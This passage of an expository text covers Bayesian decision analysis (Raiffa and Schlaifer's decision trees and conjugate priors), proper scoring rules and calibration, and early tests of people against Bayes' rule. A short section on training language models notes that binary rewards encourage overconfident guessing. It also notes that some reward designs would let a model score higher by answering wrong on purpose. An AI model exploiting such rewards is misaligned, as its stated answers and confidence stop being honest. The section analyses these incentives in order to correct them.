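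The manager calculates the probabilities in the last column from her prior and the test's accuracy. The result is favourable if the market is good and the test is right, which has probability $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, or if the market is bad and the test is wrong, which has probability $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. The total probability of a favourable result is therefore 0.44. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a good market after a favourable result is 0.32/0.44, about 73%. After an unfavourable result it is 0.08/0.56, about 14%.

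She then solves the tree from the tips back to the root. After a favourable result, launching is worth about $2.82 million on average, so she would launch. After an unfavourable one it would lose about $1.86 million, so she would stay out and get nothing. The branch with the test market is therefore worth $0.44 \times 2.82 + 0.56 \times 0$, which is $1.24 million before she pays for the test. Raiffa and Schlaifer called this procedure "averaging out and folding back". In their notation, with $e$ for the experiment, $z$ for its outcome, $a$ for the final act and $\theta$ for the true state, the best expected utility is

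$$u^* = \max_e \; E_{z \mid e} \; \max_a \; E_{\theta \mid z} \; u(e, z, a, \theta).$$

She performs the operations from right to left, averaging over the states, choosing the best act, averaging over the possible results, and then choosing the best experiment.

Frequency statisticians could not complete this tree because, as with the buyer's lot of parts, they accepted the accuracy of the test but not the prior. Move 2 requires the probability of a favourable result when nobody knows what the market is like, and move 4 requires the probability of a good market given the result. Both calculations start from the manager's 0.4. Raiffa said this was why he had little need for decision trees at Columbia. He had drawn trees for games in *Games and Decisions*, his 1957 book with the psychologist Duncan Luce, but in those games all the players knew the objective probabilities of every chance move.

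At the Business School, Howard Raiffa drew decision trees because students without much mathematics could not follow the argument otherwise. Soon he could not formulate a problem without one himself, and people called him "Mr. Decision Tree".

### What information is worth

The same figures give the value of information. With a perfect forecast, the manager would launch only in a good market. Before hearing the forecast, she would expect to make $0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$ million dollars, compared with $0.2 million if she acts now. Perfect information is therefore worth $1.8 million to her. This equals the expected loss she avoids, a 60% chance of losing $3 million. She can reject any study that costs more than $1.8 million, however good it is, without analysing it further.

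Before subtracting its cost, the test market raises her expected value by $1.04 million, from $0.2 million to $1.24 million. It has a 48% chance of keeping her out of a bad market, which adds $1.44 million to her expected value, and an 8% chance of keeping her out of a good one, which subtracts $0.40 million. If the test costs $300,000, she should run it, because she will be $740,000 better off on average.

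Raiffa and Schlaifer called this kind of calculation preposterior analysis, because the analyst works out the posterior for every possible result before the experiment is run. Terminal analysis begins once the result is known and ignores the results that did not occur. A Bayesian therefore considers results that never happen, but only while deciding whether to pay for the experiment.

Information has value only if it might change what the manager does. If the test market were right 52% of the time, launching would still be the better choice after an unfavourable result, and the test would be worth nothing. Even a test that would guide her choice can cost too much. In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, an engineer can test an electronic component before deciding whether to adjust it by hand. If he tests it, he should adjust it only when the result is bad. But the test is expensive and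 unreliable, and this plan has an expected utility of 76, compared with 82 for adjusting without testing.

The value of a test also depends heavily on the prior. A manager who gave a good market a probability of 0.7 would find the same test market worth only $20,000, because even an unfavourable result would make staying out only slightly better than entering. These subtractions treat utility as proportional to money, so they would mislead a company that a $3 million loss would bankrupt.

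### A prior that can absorb a count

Few markets are simply good or bad. The manager may instead want to know the proportion $p$ of shoppers who would buy the product, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Her prior is then a curve over these values, and after each sample she has to multiply the curve by the likelihood and rescale it. This calculation was a serious obstacle in 1961, especially in preposterior analysis, where she has to repeat it for every possible sample.

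Raiffa and Schlaifer's solution was to choose the prior from a family of curves that has the same algebraic form as the likelihood. They called these conjugate priors. If $r$ out of $n$ shoppers buy, the likelihood is proportional to $p^{r}(1-p)^{n-r}$. The matching family is the beta distributions, whose density is proportional to

$$p^{\,r'-1}(1-p)^{\,n'-r'-1}.$$

Multiplying the two expressions only adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with

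$$r'' = r' + r, \qquad n'' = n' + n.$$

The prior mean is $r'/n'$ and the posterior mean is $r''/n''$. The manager can think of her prior as an imaginary sample of $n'$ shoppers, of whom $r'$ bought.

Suppose she expects about 20% of shoppers to buy and gives that opinion as much weight as a sample of ten people. Then $r' = 2$ and $n' = 10$. She interviews 40 shoppers and 14 of them buy. Now $r'' = 16$ and $n'' = 50$, and her estimate is 32%, close to the 35% in the sample. If she had held her opinion ten times as firmly, with $r' = 20$ and $n' = 100$, the same interviews would have raised her estimate only to about 24%.

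The addition also makes preposterior analysis manageable. Suppose the launch gains $100,000 for every percentage point that $p$ is above 25% and loses $100,000 for every point below. The manager's prior mean is 20%, so she expects a launch to lose $500,000 and would not launch without more information. Because profit is linear in $p$, her decision depends only on the posterior mean, and a sample is useful if it might raise that mean above 25%.

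If she interviews one shopper, there is a 20% chance that he buys, which would raise her mean to 3/11, or about 27%. Launching would then be worth about $227,000, so the interview is worth a fifth of that, about $45,000. The same method with larger samples gives the following values:

| Shoppers interviewed | Value of the sample | Value less cost, at $1,000 per interview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45,000 | $44,000 |
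| 10 | $168,000 | $158,000 |
| 40 | $254,000 | $214,000 |
| 100 | $280,000 | $180,000 |

Perfect information would be worth about $300,000, so the last 60 interviews cost far more than they are worth. The manager chooses the sample size by comparing the interviews' cost with their value to her, whereas frequency statisticians usually chose it to achieve a given error rate. Raiffa and Schlaifer provided charts for finding the best sample size when observations follow a Normal distribution, and an approximation for counts like this one. They called the distribution of the unknown posterior mean the "preposterous distribution", a joke that Raiffa attributed to their students.

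Fienberg noted that special cases of conjugate priors go back at least to the nineteenth century, but he knew of no earlier general treatment. The method works only where a fixed number of statistics, such as $r$ and $n$, can summarise a sample of any size. It also limits which opinions a person can express. For example, a manager might think that the product will either catch on with 40% of shoppers or flop with 5%, but no beta distribution has peaks at those two values. Raiffa and Schlaifer admitted that their family of priors for Normal data could not represent firm views about the mean combined with vague ones about the spread.

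### The statisticians' objections

Even statisticians who shared Raiffa and Schlaifer's philosophy doubted that the approach was practical. It looked too complicated, and they expected real experts to refuse to put numbers on their judgments. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote the 1961 book largely to answer the first objection, by showing that subjectivists could do whatever objectivists could do, "only better". But the book was hard to read. They apologised for not supplying a magnifying glass to decipher the symbols, and Savage, who reviewed the manuscript favourably, called the notation dazzlingly intricate. Raiffa estimated that the first printing sold perhaps 300 copies.

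To address the doubt about experts, Raiffa and Schlaifer and their students collected probabilities from design engineers and marketing specialists, many of them at DuPont and Ford. The experts were willing to cooperate, but the ranges they gave were too narrow, and their answers could change with the wording of a question. Raiffa and Schlaifer learned to ask the same thing in two ways and confront the expert with any inconsistency. They used the word "echt" (genuine) only for Bayesians who asked people for such judgments.

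The deeper objection, which Raiffa had met at Columbia, was that science has no room for opinion. Savage replied that he would rather build on the shifting sands of subjective probability than on a void, a reply Raiffa liked to repeat.

Raiffa and Schlaifer made a more conciliatory argument, that their method completed the classical theory. In Wald's scheme, a statistician compares plans state by state, without a prior. Suppose the test market in the launch problem is free. Launching makes $5 million in a good market and loses $3 million in a bad one. Staying out makes nothing in either. Following the test result makes $4 million on average in a good market and loses $0.6 million on average in a bad one. No plan is best in both markets, so the statistician has to weigh one market against the other.

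Raiffa and Schlaifer made three assumptions about how a consistent person ranks such pairs of numbers. She prefers a plan that does better in one state and at least as well in the other. A small loss in one state can always be offset by a small gain in the other. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, if she is indifferent between two plans, she remains indifferent when each is mixed with the same third plan. On a graph with one axis for each state, these assumptions make her lines of indifference straight and parallel. She must therefore rank plans by a weighted average with fixed weights, and positive weights that add up to one obey the laws of probability. For example, someone who is indifferent between launching and staying out gives a good market a weight of 3/8. A statistician who dislikes the word "prior" may regard the probabilities as merely a weighting device.

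A disagreement about priors is harmless when it doesn't change the best plan. If the test is free, following its result is the best plan for anyone who puts the probability of a good market between about 13% and 71%. Members of a committee could disagree widely within that range and still choose the same plan, though they would not agree on how much to pay for the test.

The argument for using weights is strong, but the claim that it removes any conflict with the school of Neyman and Pearson is much less convincing, since the same book explains why that school's tests and estimates give different answers for the same ten trials. The proof, like Savage's theorem, also leaves open which weights to use. The book argues that a responsible manager's judgments usually rest on a great deal of objective evidence, and that writing them down helps her act consistently with it. It criticizes the usual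 alternative of treating .05 and .95 with the "superstitious awe" that people reserve for the number 13.

Other critics said that reasonable people "satisfice", settling for a course of action that is good enough, rather than optimise. Raiffa and Schlaifer agreed that a search for the best of all possible acts is hopeless. In their view, the decision maker first picks out a few serious contenders by intuition, and should use formal analysis only where she expects the benefit to justify the effort. They treated further analysis as an experiment, with a cost and an expected value. She could also analyse formally whether to do that analysis, but she cannot keep adding such steps forever, so at some point she has to rely on judgment.

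They answered the complaint that costs and profits are often uncertain too by pointing out that she can split the states further, as Savage did with the omelet. She can often avoid this by using an average, such as the average cost of a defective part. This works when utility is linear in the cost and she can learn nothing about the cost from the number of defects or the sample.

### From statistics to decision analysis

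From 1961 to 1964, Raiffa and Schlaifer ran a weekly seminar called Decision Under Uncertainty. Half-formed ideas had priority, and the group finished each topic before starting another. Between meetings, a few members exchanged many memos about what people had said and should have said. Fienberg, then a graduate student, found the seminar after asking around Harvard's statistics department for an alternative to the Neyman–Pearson course he was taking. By then, Raiffa and Schlaifer were losing interest in statistics.

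One cause was a thesis by Jack Grayson, a finance student at the Business School, about oil wildcatters, the independent operators who drill exploratory wells. (Raiffa's recollections place it anywhere between 1960 and 1962.) Grayson had meant to describe how the wildcatters made decisions, but Raiffa persuaded him to ask how they should make them: which surveys and expert opinions to pay for, and how to form syndicates to share the risk.

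The 1961 book already contained a simplified version of the wildcatter's problem, in which he has to drill or sell his rights and can first pay for a seismic survey. The best plan has an expected utility of 15.25 with the survey and 0 without it. The example is unusual because solving the tree doesn't require Bayes' rule. The geologist can assess the probabilities for move 4 directly from drilling records of how often each kind of underground structure yields oil. For this reason Raiffa and Schlaifer thought it misleading to call their approach "Bayesian", though they sometimes used the word for lack of a better one.

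Real wildcatters' decisions fit the four moves even less well. Drilling an exploratory well is both a final act and an experiment, because the operator may strike oil and in any case learns about the surrounding field. Business cases were also hard to fit into the statistical format, which Raiffa came to find "hobbling". A single decision might depend on a production manager's view of costs, a marketing specialist's view of demand and a financial expert's view of interest rates, with no way to sample any of these quantities.

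With the statistician John Pratt, Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote a more accessible version of the 1961 book, with hundreds of exercises. McGraw-Hill distributed the unfinished text, some 1,000 pages long, in a blue cardboard binder, and readers called it the "blue monster". Raiffa and Schlaifer then lost interest in finishing it, and Schlaifer refused any further involvement because he thought the book was holding back progress. Pratt did most of the revision, and the finished book appeared only in 1995, the year after Schlaifer's death. After leaving the textbook, Schlaifer had turned to a required course in managerial economics for all 800 first-year students. Some of the less numerate students did not appreciate the course, and at the end of one semester students burned one of his books.

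Raiffa, who took a joint chair with the economics department in 1964, found problems of the same kind in medicine and public policy. "Managerial economist" no longer seemed to describe his work, so he began to call himself a decision analyst. Ronald Howard at Stanford had independently chosen the same name for his own work.

Raiffa wrote *Decision Analysis* (1968) as a series of lectures. It drew on a 1964 paper by Pratt, Raiffa and Schlaifer that, according to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, derived utility and subjective probability together as a prescriptive theory. Bell quotes the book's opening paragraph, where Raiffa complains that most people argue about decisions as if someone else, "someone none too bright", had to make them. Raiffa then asks the reader to take the decision maker's place.

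More than thirty years later, Raiffa wrote that he had "completely missed the boat" with this book. He had been captivated by the mathematics and had neglected to cover how to recognise a problem worth analysing, work out what one wants, and think of alternatives. The 1961 book had also left these steps to intuition, but openly and on principle.

The omission can matter more than any refinement of the calculation. Suppose the manager considering the $5 million launch could also start in one region, gaining $2 million if the market is good and losing $0.5 million if it is bad. The regional launch is worth $0.5 million on average, more than twice as much as the national launch, and adding it as an option lowers the value of the test market from $1.04 million to $0.74 million. Solving the original tree correctly would not reveal this option. In 1999 Raiffa, John Hammond and Ralph Keeney published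 *Smart Choices*, a guide for general readers that begins with the steps Raiffa had left out.

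## Proper scoring rules: how to measure a belief

The launch analysis at Harvard relied on the manager's statement that a good market had a probability of 0.4. Raiffa and Schlaifer could check such a figure against her other answers, but careless or dishonest answers can still be consistent. For 0.4 to measure her belief, something she cares about has to depend on her answer, so that she expects to do worse if she says 0.5 instead.

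### Bets

De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. She names the price, and an opponent then decides how many tickets to trade and whether she buys or sells them.

Suppose the manager prices a ticket on her product's success at $0.40 and a ticket on its failure at $0.70. The opponent sells her one of each:

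| Her gain or loss | Product succeeds | Product fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on success, bought for $0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |
| Ticket on failure, bought for $0.70 | −$0.70 | +$0.30 |
| Both | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If her prices added up to less than $1, the opponent would buy both tickets from her instead. A similar trade works whenever two events exclude each other and her price for "one or the other" differs from the sum of their separate prices. Prices that obey the laws of probability are safe. Her average gain from any set of trades, weighted by those probabilities, is zero, and it would be negative if she lost in every case. Nau's *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* proves a general version of this theorem, that either the prices obey the laws or someone betting against them can be sure to win.

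The argument holds even if nobody is trying to exploit the manager, because she values the two tickets at $1.10 when together they are worth exactly $1. A critic can reply that she might accept either bet alone and refuse the pair. That is reasonable if she can't easily afford the second bet, but much less so when the sums are small and she can see that the pair pays $1 for certain.

Bets are better at exposing inconsistency than at measuring belief. Suppose the manager thinks success has a probability of 0.4 but suspects that her opponent puts it at 0.7. If she quotes $0.69, he will buy a ticket that she values at only $0.40, and her price will reveal her guess about his belief instead of her own belief. His eagerness to trade may also convince her that he knows something, so that the measurement changes her belief. She also has little reason to think hard when only a dollar is at stake,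 while with a million dollars at stake her price depends on her attitude to risk as well as on her belief.

### A penalty that honesty minimises

An opponent is unnecessary if the analyst fixes in advance what each report will cost. The person reports a number $r$ for an event, the analyst records $x = 1$ if the event happens and $x = 0$ if it does not, and she pays a penalty $S(r, x)$. If her belief is $p$, she expects to pay

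$$p\,S(r,1) + (1-p)\,S(r,0).$$

A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief $p$, reporting $r = p$ minimizes the expected penalty. It is strictly proper if $r = p$ is the only report that does.

The quadratic rule sets the penalty at $(r - x)^2$. The expected penalty is $p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2$, and its derivative with respect to $r$ is

$$-2p(1-r) + 2(1-p)r = 2(r-p).$$

This is negative when $r$ is below $p$ and positive when $r$ is above it, so the expected penalty is lowest at $r = p$. There it equals $p(1-p)$, and a report that misses $p$ by some distance adds the square of that distance. It might seem simpler to charge the distance $|r - x|$ itself, but that rule fails. Here are the expected penalties for someone whose belief is 0.7, with the logarithmic rule added for comparison:

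| Report | Quadratic | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

Under the linear penalty she does best by claiming certainty, and a person with any belief above one half would do the same.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could raise their scores by "hedging" or "playing the system" instead of stating what they thought would happen. To prevent this, he proposed a proper rule, the quadratic penalty now usually called the Brier score. He added up the penalties for rain and for no rain, which doubles the figures used here. On that scale, ten actual rain forecasts received a penalty of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.3 every time would have received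 0.42.

### The logarithmic rule

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952. The penalty is $-\ln r$, where $r$ is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It rises from zero when $r = 1$ to infinity when $r = 0$.

When there are three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only smooth proper rule, up to a change of scale, whose score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose one analyst gives high, medium and low sales probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a second gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and sales turn out to be high. Both analysts receive a penalty of 0.69 under the logarithmic rule. Under the quadratic rule, which sums the squared errors over the three outcomes, the first analyst's penalty is 0.42 and the second's is 0.375.

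To see why only the logarithm works, suppose the penalty is some function $s$ of the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecaster with beliefs $p_1, p_2, p_3$ will move probability from one outcome to another as long as this lowers her expected penalty. She will stop at her true beliefs only if

$$p_1 s'(p_1) = p_2 s'(p_2) = p_3 s'(p_3).$$

This has to hold for every set of beliefs. With three or more outcomes, she can keep $p_1$ fixed while varying $p_2$, so $t\,s'(t)$ must be the same constant for every $t$, and only logarithms have that property. With two outcomes, $p_2$ has to be $1 - p_1$, so the condition only requires $t\,s'(t)$ to equal $(1 - t)\,s'(1 - t)$, and the quadratic rule meets it as well.

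Statisticians disagree about whether a score should ignore the probabilities a forecast gave to values that did not occur. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, report José Bernardo's view that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to values very close to the true one. Atmospheric scientists have answered that a forecast should get credit for coming close. If the temperature reaches 21 degrees, a forecaster who expected 20 did better than one who expected 5, even if both gave 21 the same small probability. The atmospheric scientists seem right about temperatures, since someone who dressed for 20 degrees will be comfortable at 21.

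### Where proper rules come from

John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, stated the general idea of a proper rule in 1956 and described every such rule for a finite number of outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him with the first clear statement of the modern concept. The word "proper" apparently comes from a 1968 article by the forecasting researchers Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

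Savage worked out the theory for personal probability in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations*. According to Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, the article grew out of at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti and appeared in December 1971, a month after Savage's death. Hendrickson and Buehler's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971), published the same month, used the mathematics of convex functions to extend McCarthy's result.

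The result is easiest to follow with rewards instead of penalties. Take any convex function $G$ on the numbers from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never bends downward, and pay the forecaster

$$G(r) + (1-r)\,G'(r) \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad G(r) - r\,G'(r) \ \text{ if it does not}.$$

A forecaster with belief $p$ then expects a score of $G(r) + (p - r)\,G'(r)$, which is the height at $p$ of the tangent to the curve at $r$. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so she cannot expect more than $G(p)$, and she expects exactly that if she reports $r = p$. Apart from some technical conditions on infinite scores, every proper rule has this form, and a rule is strictly proper if its curve has no straight stretches.

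The curve $G(r) = r^2 - r$ gives the quadratic rule, with rewards of $-(1-r)^2$ and $-r^2$. At a belief of 0.7, the curve's height is −0.21. The tangent at 0.9 has slope 0.8 and passes through −0.09, so its height at 0.7 is $-0.09 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = -0.25$. The heights −0.21 and −0.25 are the figures in the table above with the sign reversed.

The choice among proper rules still matters, because they can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. Suppose it rains on 1% of days in a desert town, and one forecaster always gives a 0% chance of rain while another always gives 10%. The first has the lower average penalty under the quadratic rule, 0.010 against 0.018. Under the logarithmic rule, the first forecaster's average penalty is infinite and the second's is 0.13.

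Mark Schervish connected the choice of scoring rule to decisions. He showed that, under mild conditions, a proper rule is equivalent to a weighted mixture of simple problems in which someone acts if the probability exceeds a threshold. In the launch problem, the threshold is 3/8, where the manager is indifferent. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally, and the logarithmic rule puts far more weight on those near 0 and 1. An analyst whose clients worry about rare disasters therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic rule. However, a forecaster who assigns probability zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty under that rule, and later forecasts can't bring the average back.

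### Calibration and what it leaves out

Allan Murphy showed how to split an average quadratic score into three parts. Sort the forecasts by the number stated. Let $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts state the probability $f_k$, let $o_k$ be the fraction of those occasions on which the event happened, and let $\bar{o}$ be the fraction overall. Then

$$\text{score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

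Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 40 days, and it rains on 28 of them (70%). On another 60 days the forecaster gives a 20% chance, and it rains on 6 of them (10%). Overall, it rains on 34% of the 100 days.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.4 × 0.10² + 0.6 × 0.10² | 0.010 |
| Resolution | 0.4 × 0.36² + 0.6 × 0.24² | 0.086 |
| Uncertainty | 0.34 × 0.66 | 0.224 |
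| Score | 0.010 − 0.086 + 0.224 | 0.148 |

Uncertainty depends only on the weather. Resolution measures how well she separates wet days from dry ones, whatever probabilities she gives them. If she had said 70% and 10%, she would have had no calibration error and scored 0.138. A colleague who said 34% every day would also be perfectly calibrated, but with no resolution he would score 0.224. Waghmare and Ziegel split the score in a similar way for proper rules in general.

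Savage imagined an expert who always gives a tiny probability to what actually happens, and to nothing else. This expert is as useful as an omniscient one, because a client can reverse his forecasts. Savage called him a "perfect fool" and pointed out that nobody would adopt his opinions as they stand. His forecasts have perfect resolution but terrible calibration. Savage thought that correcting an expert in this way might put both parties on "the escalator to perdition", because an expert who suspects the correction may adjust his forecasts to allow for it.

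Brier compared stated and observed probabilities for 85 rain forecasts:

| Stated probability of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

The forecasts had some resolution, since rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose. But the forecasters overstated the chance of rain, by at least 30 percentage points in the top band, and Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale. The bands contain only 17 forecasts on average, and these were early experiments by a research group, so the table is weak evidence of how well professionals forecast after years of feedback.

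The US National Weather Service later adopted a slightly modified Brier score for rain probabilities, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988). Online forecasting tournaments also use proper rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

Adjusting a proper score can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast by the largest possible improvement, so that they can compare wet places with dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting "skill score" is generally improper. For the Brier version, however, Murphy had shown that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

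### When the forecaster cares about more than the score

The proofs assume that the forecaster wants only to minimize her expected penalty. If the analyst pays her in money, this assumption holds only if her utility is proportional to money.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a product has a 0.7 chance of success. Her utility is the square root of her money, and the analyst pays her $1,000 minus $1,000 times the quadratic penalty. An honest report would pay $910 if the product succeeds and $510 if it fails. She can narrow that gap by moving her report toward one half, and her best report is about 0.65. Now suppose she will also get a $1,000 bonus if the product succeeds. She needs the money more if it fails, so she insures herself against failure by lowering her report further, to about 0.58.

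Savage hoped that small or symbolic payments would solve the problem, since almost anyone's utility is close to linear over small sums. But such payments give the respondent little reason to think carefully. Even with $1,000 at stake, a report that differs from her belief by 0.05 costs her only $2.50 on average.

Another solution is to pay the forecaster in lottery tickets. She wins a fixed prize with probability $1 - (r - x)^2$ and otherwise gets nothing. An expected-utility maximiser wants the highest chance of the prize, whatever her attitude to risk. With a belief of 0.7, she wins with probability 79% if she reports 0.7 and 75% if she reports 0.9. The method assumes that she combines the uncertainty about the event and the lottery into a single probability of winning, and experiments testing that assumption have had mixed results.

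Lottery tickets do nothing about outside stakes and can make them worse. For the forecaster with square-root utility and a belief of 0.7, the best reports are:

| Her other stake in the event | Paid in money | Paid in chances of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| $1,000 bonus if the product succeeds | 0.58 | 0.49 |

With the bonus, the prize is worth much less to her after a success than after a failure, so she shifts her report to raise her chance of winning the prize after a failure. The husband in Aumann's example has the same problem. Under this scheme he would report a 75% chance that his wife survives instead of 50%, the same wrong figure that an observer would infer from his bets. A scoring rule measures belief through choice, so it shares this weakness with Savage's theory.

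An analyst can also estimate the forecaster's utility function separately and correct her report for it, but each of these corrections adds an assumption. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) describes a wide gap between the theoretical literature, which stresses the need for strong auxiliary assumptions, and the equally large empirical literature.

Savage pointed out that some forecasts can never be scored, whatever the form of payment, because the forecast itself can lead people to choose an action that keeps the outcome from being observed. Suppose an oil company asks a geologist about a well and will drill only if he is optimistic. If he is pessimistic, the company doesn't drill and nobody can ever score his forecast. The same is true of forecasts about surgery that a patient declines or a product that a company never launches. Decision analysts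 ask for probabilities in order to make such decisions, so this problem limits the method more severely than risk aversion does. In the passages that Sono quotes, Savage suggests that giving the expert a share in the business might get around it.

He also doubted that anyone could design a serious cash incentive for probabilities of one in a million. Even for some ordinary events, people have no precise probability in mind. The philosopher Patrick Suppes observed in *The Measurement of Belief* that almost everyone who has thought about the subject is uneasy about always asking for the next decimal place. Savage reported that people who had experimented on themselves and others generally felt that practice with scoring rules reduces vagueness, but he admitted that this would be hard to test. Consulting analysts mostly rely on structured interviews and use scoring rules for training and checking.

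### Accuracy as a reason for coherence

The Dutch book argument relies on the prospect of losing money, which seems the wrong kind of reason for a belief. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proposed an argument based only on accuracy. It treats the score as a measure of how far a person's beliefs are from the truth, whether or not anyone has to pay it as a penalty.

The manager who priced success at 0.40 and failure at 0.70 can serve again, with those numbers now taken as her degrees of belief. Compare them with 0.35 and 0.65, which add up to 1:

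| Beliefs in success and failure | Total quadratic penalty if it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.70 | 0.850 | 0.250 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.245 |

The second pair is closer to the truth whatever happens, and she can see this without knowing anything about the market. De Finetti had already proved the general result for the quadratic rule. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2009) extended it to other proper rules. For any incoherent set of beliefs, there is a coherent set that scores better in every possible case. No rival to a coherent set does at least as well in every case and better in some. The proof assumes that the rule is continuous and adds up separate scores for each event, though later authors have dropped the second condition.

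The main objection is that the choice of scoring rule already favours probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a person gives each of them a probability of one third. Under the linear penalty she scores $2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3$ whoever wins. Someone who gives every candidate a probability of zero, which is incoherent, scores 1 whoever wins, so the linear penalty reverses the theorem's conclusion. Even a small change to the exponent in the squared penalty matters. If the exponent is 2.01, giving each candidate about 0.335 scores better than giving each one third, whoever wins.

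Defenders answer that the linear measure is bad because it is improper. A person who knows that the winner will be drawn by a fair three-way lottery ought to give each candidate one third, and under a sensible measure of accuracy she should not then expect a different belief to score better. This is a good reply when the chances are known, but it is weaker as a foundation for all belief. It assumes that a probability is the right response to at least some evidence, and a sceptic can ask why the lottery case should determine how we measure accuracy elsewhere.

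Neither argument selects one coherent set of beliefs over another. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, stresses that "subjective" did not mean "anything goes" for de Finetti, who expected a person's probabilities to take full account of what she knows. A person can be coherent without doing this, but applying a scoring rule to a long record of her forecasts can reveal the failure.

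### Training language models to state their confidence

Developers of language models face the same problem as the Weather Bureau. In a common form of reinforcement learning, they ask a model a question with a checkable answer and give it a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is the chance of being right, so a wild guess is never worse than admitting ignorance, and the model gains nothing by describing its uncertainty accurately. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reward optimises accuracy but is not a proper score, so the resulting model is likely to be overconfident.

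*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) sets out an alternative in which the model writes out its reasoning, then an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward combines correctness with a proper score for $q$. With the quadratic rule, for example, the reward is 1 or 0 for the answer minus the penalty for the confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q = p$, it can expect

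$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

The reward needs both terms. If developers rewarded only the confidence score, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Some proper rules also fail in this combination. With the logarithmic rule, an answer that has a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of about $0.10 - 0.33 = -0.23$, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, so the model would earn more by being wrong on purpose. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), which builds on this method, accordingly describes the proof of accuracy and calibration as covering a particular class of proper rules.

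*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids the difficulty by scoring the model's confidence in an answer it has already generated. The paper uses the logarithmic rule and proves that the best possible policy is perfectly calibrated. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the method to a medical agent and describes the method as a game in which the model bets on its own answer. Developers only need to know whether each answer was right, so they don't have to collect examples labelled with the correct level of confidence.

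These proofs concern the optimum, and do not guarantee that training will reach it or that a model calibrated on one kind of question will stay calibrated on another. A model can also give calibrated predictions that are uninformative, as with the forecaster who says 34% every day.

When developers know the correct answer in advance, they may not need reinforcement learning, because they can apply the scoring rule directly to the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. With reinforcement learning, they would instead let the model pick one option at random according to those probabilities, then reward it with 1 minus the chosen option's probability if it is right, or the negative of that probability if it is wrong. On average this pushes the model toward a lower Brier score, but the sampling adds noise. *Narrow Decision Models* therefore prefers direct scoring where the answers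 are known, and reserves reinforcement learning for cases like that of Savage's geologist, where people observe only the result of the action they took.

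## People tested against Bayes' rule

A proper scoring rule gives a person a reason to report the probability she holds, but she may have reached it by handling the evidence badly. To check that, an experimenter needs a task whose correct posterior is undisputed. The psychologist Ward Edwards, who had written about Bayesian statistics with Savage, built such tasks at the University of Michigan in the early 1960s. The US Air Force paid for the work because it was designing systems in which a commander interprets incoming reports. Edwards (1965) recalled in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* that humans were widely assumed to be good at this, though hardly anyone had measured how good.

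### The poker-chip task

The experimenter has ten cloth bookbags, each holding 100 poker chips. Some contain 70 red and 30 blue, and the rest 30 red and 70 blue. He tells the participant these proportions and how many bags there are of each kind, then picks a bag at random. He draws a chip, shows it and puts it back. After each draw, the participant estimates the probability that the bag is mostly red. In one version, the participant did this for 20 chips from each of 24 bags and never learned which kind each bag was.

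Suppose there are five bags of each kind, and 12 draws produce 8 red chips and 4 blue. The prior odds are even, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{0.7^8 \times 0.3^4}{0.3^8 \times 0.7^4} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{4} \approx 29.6$$

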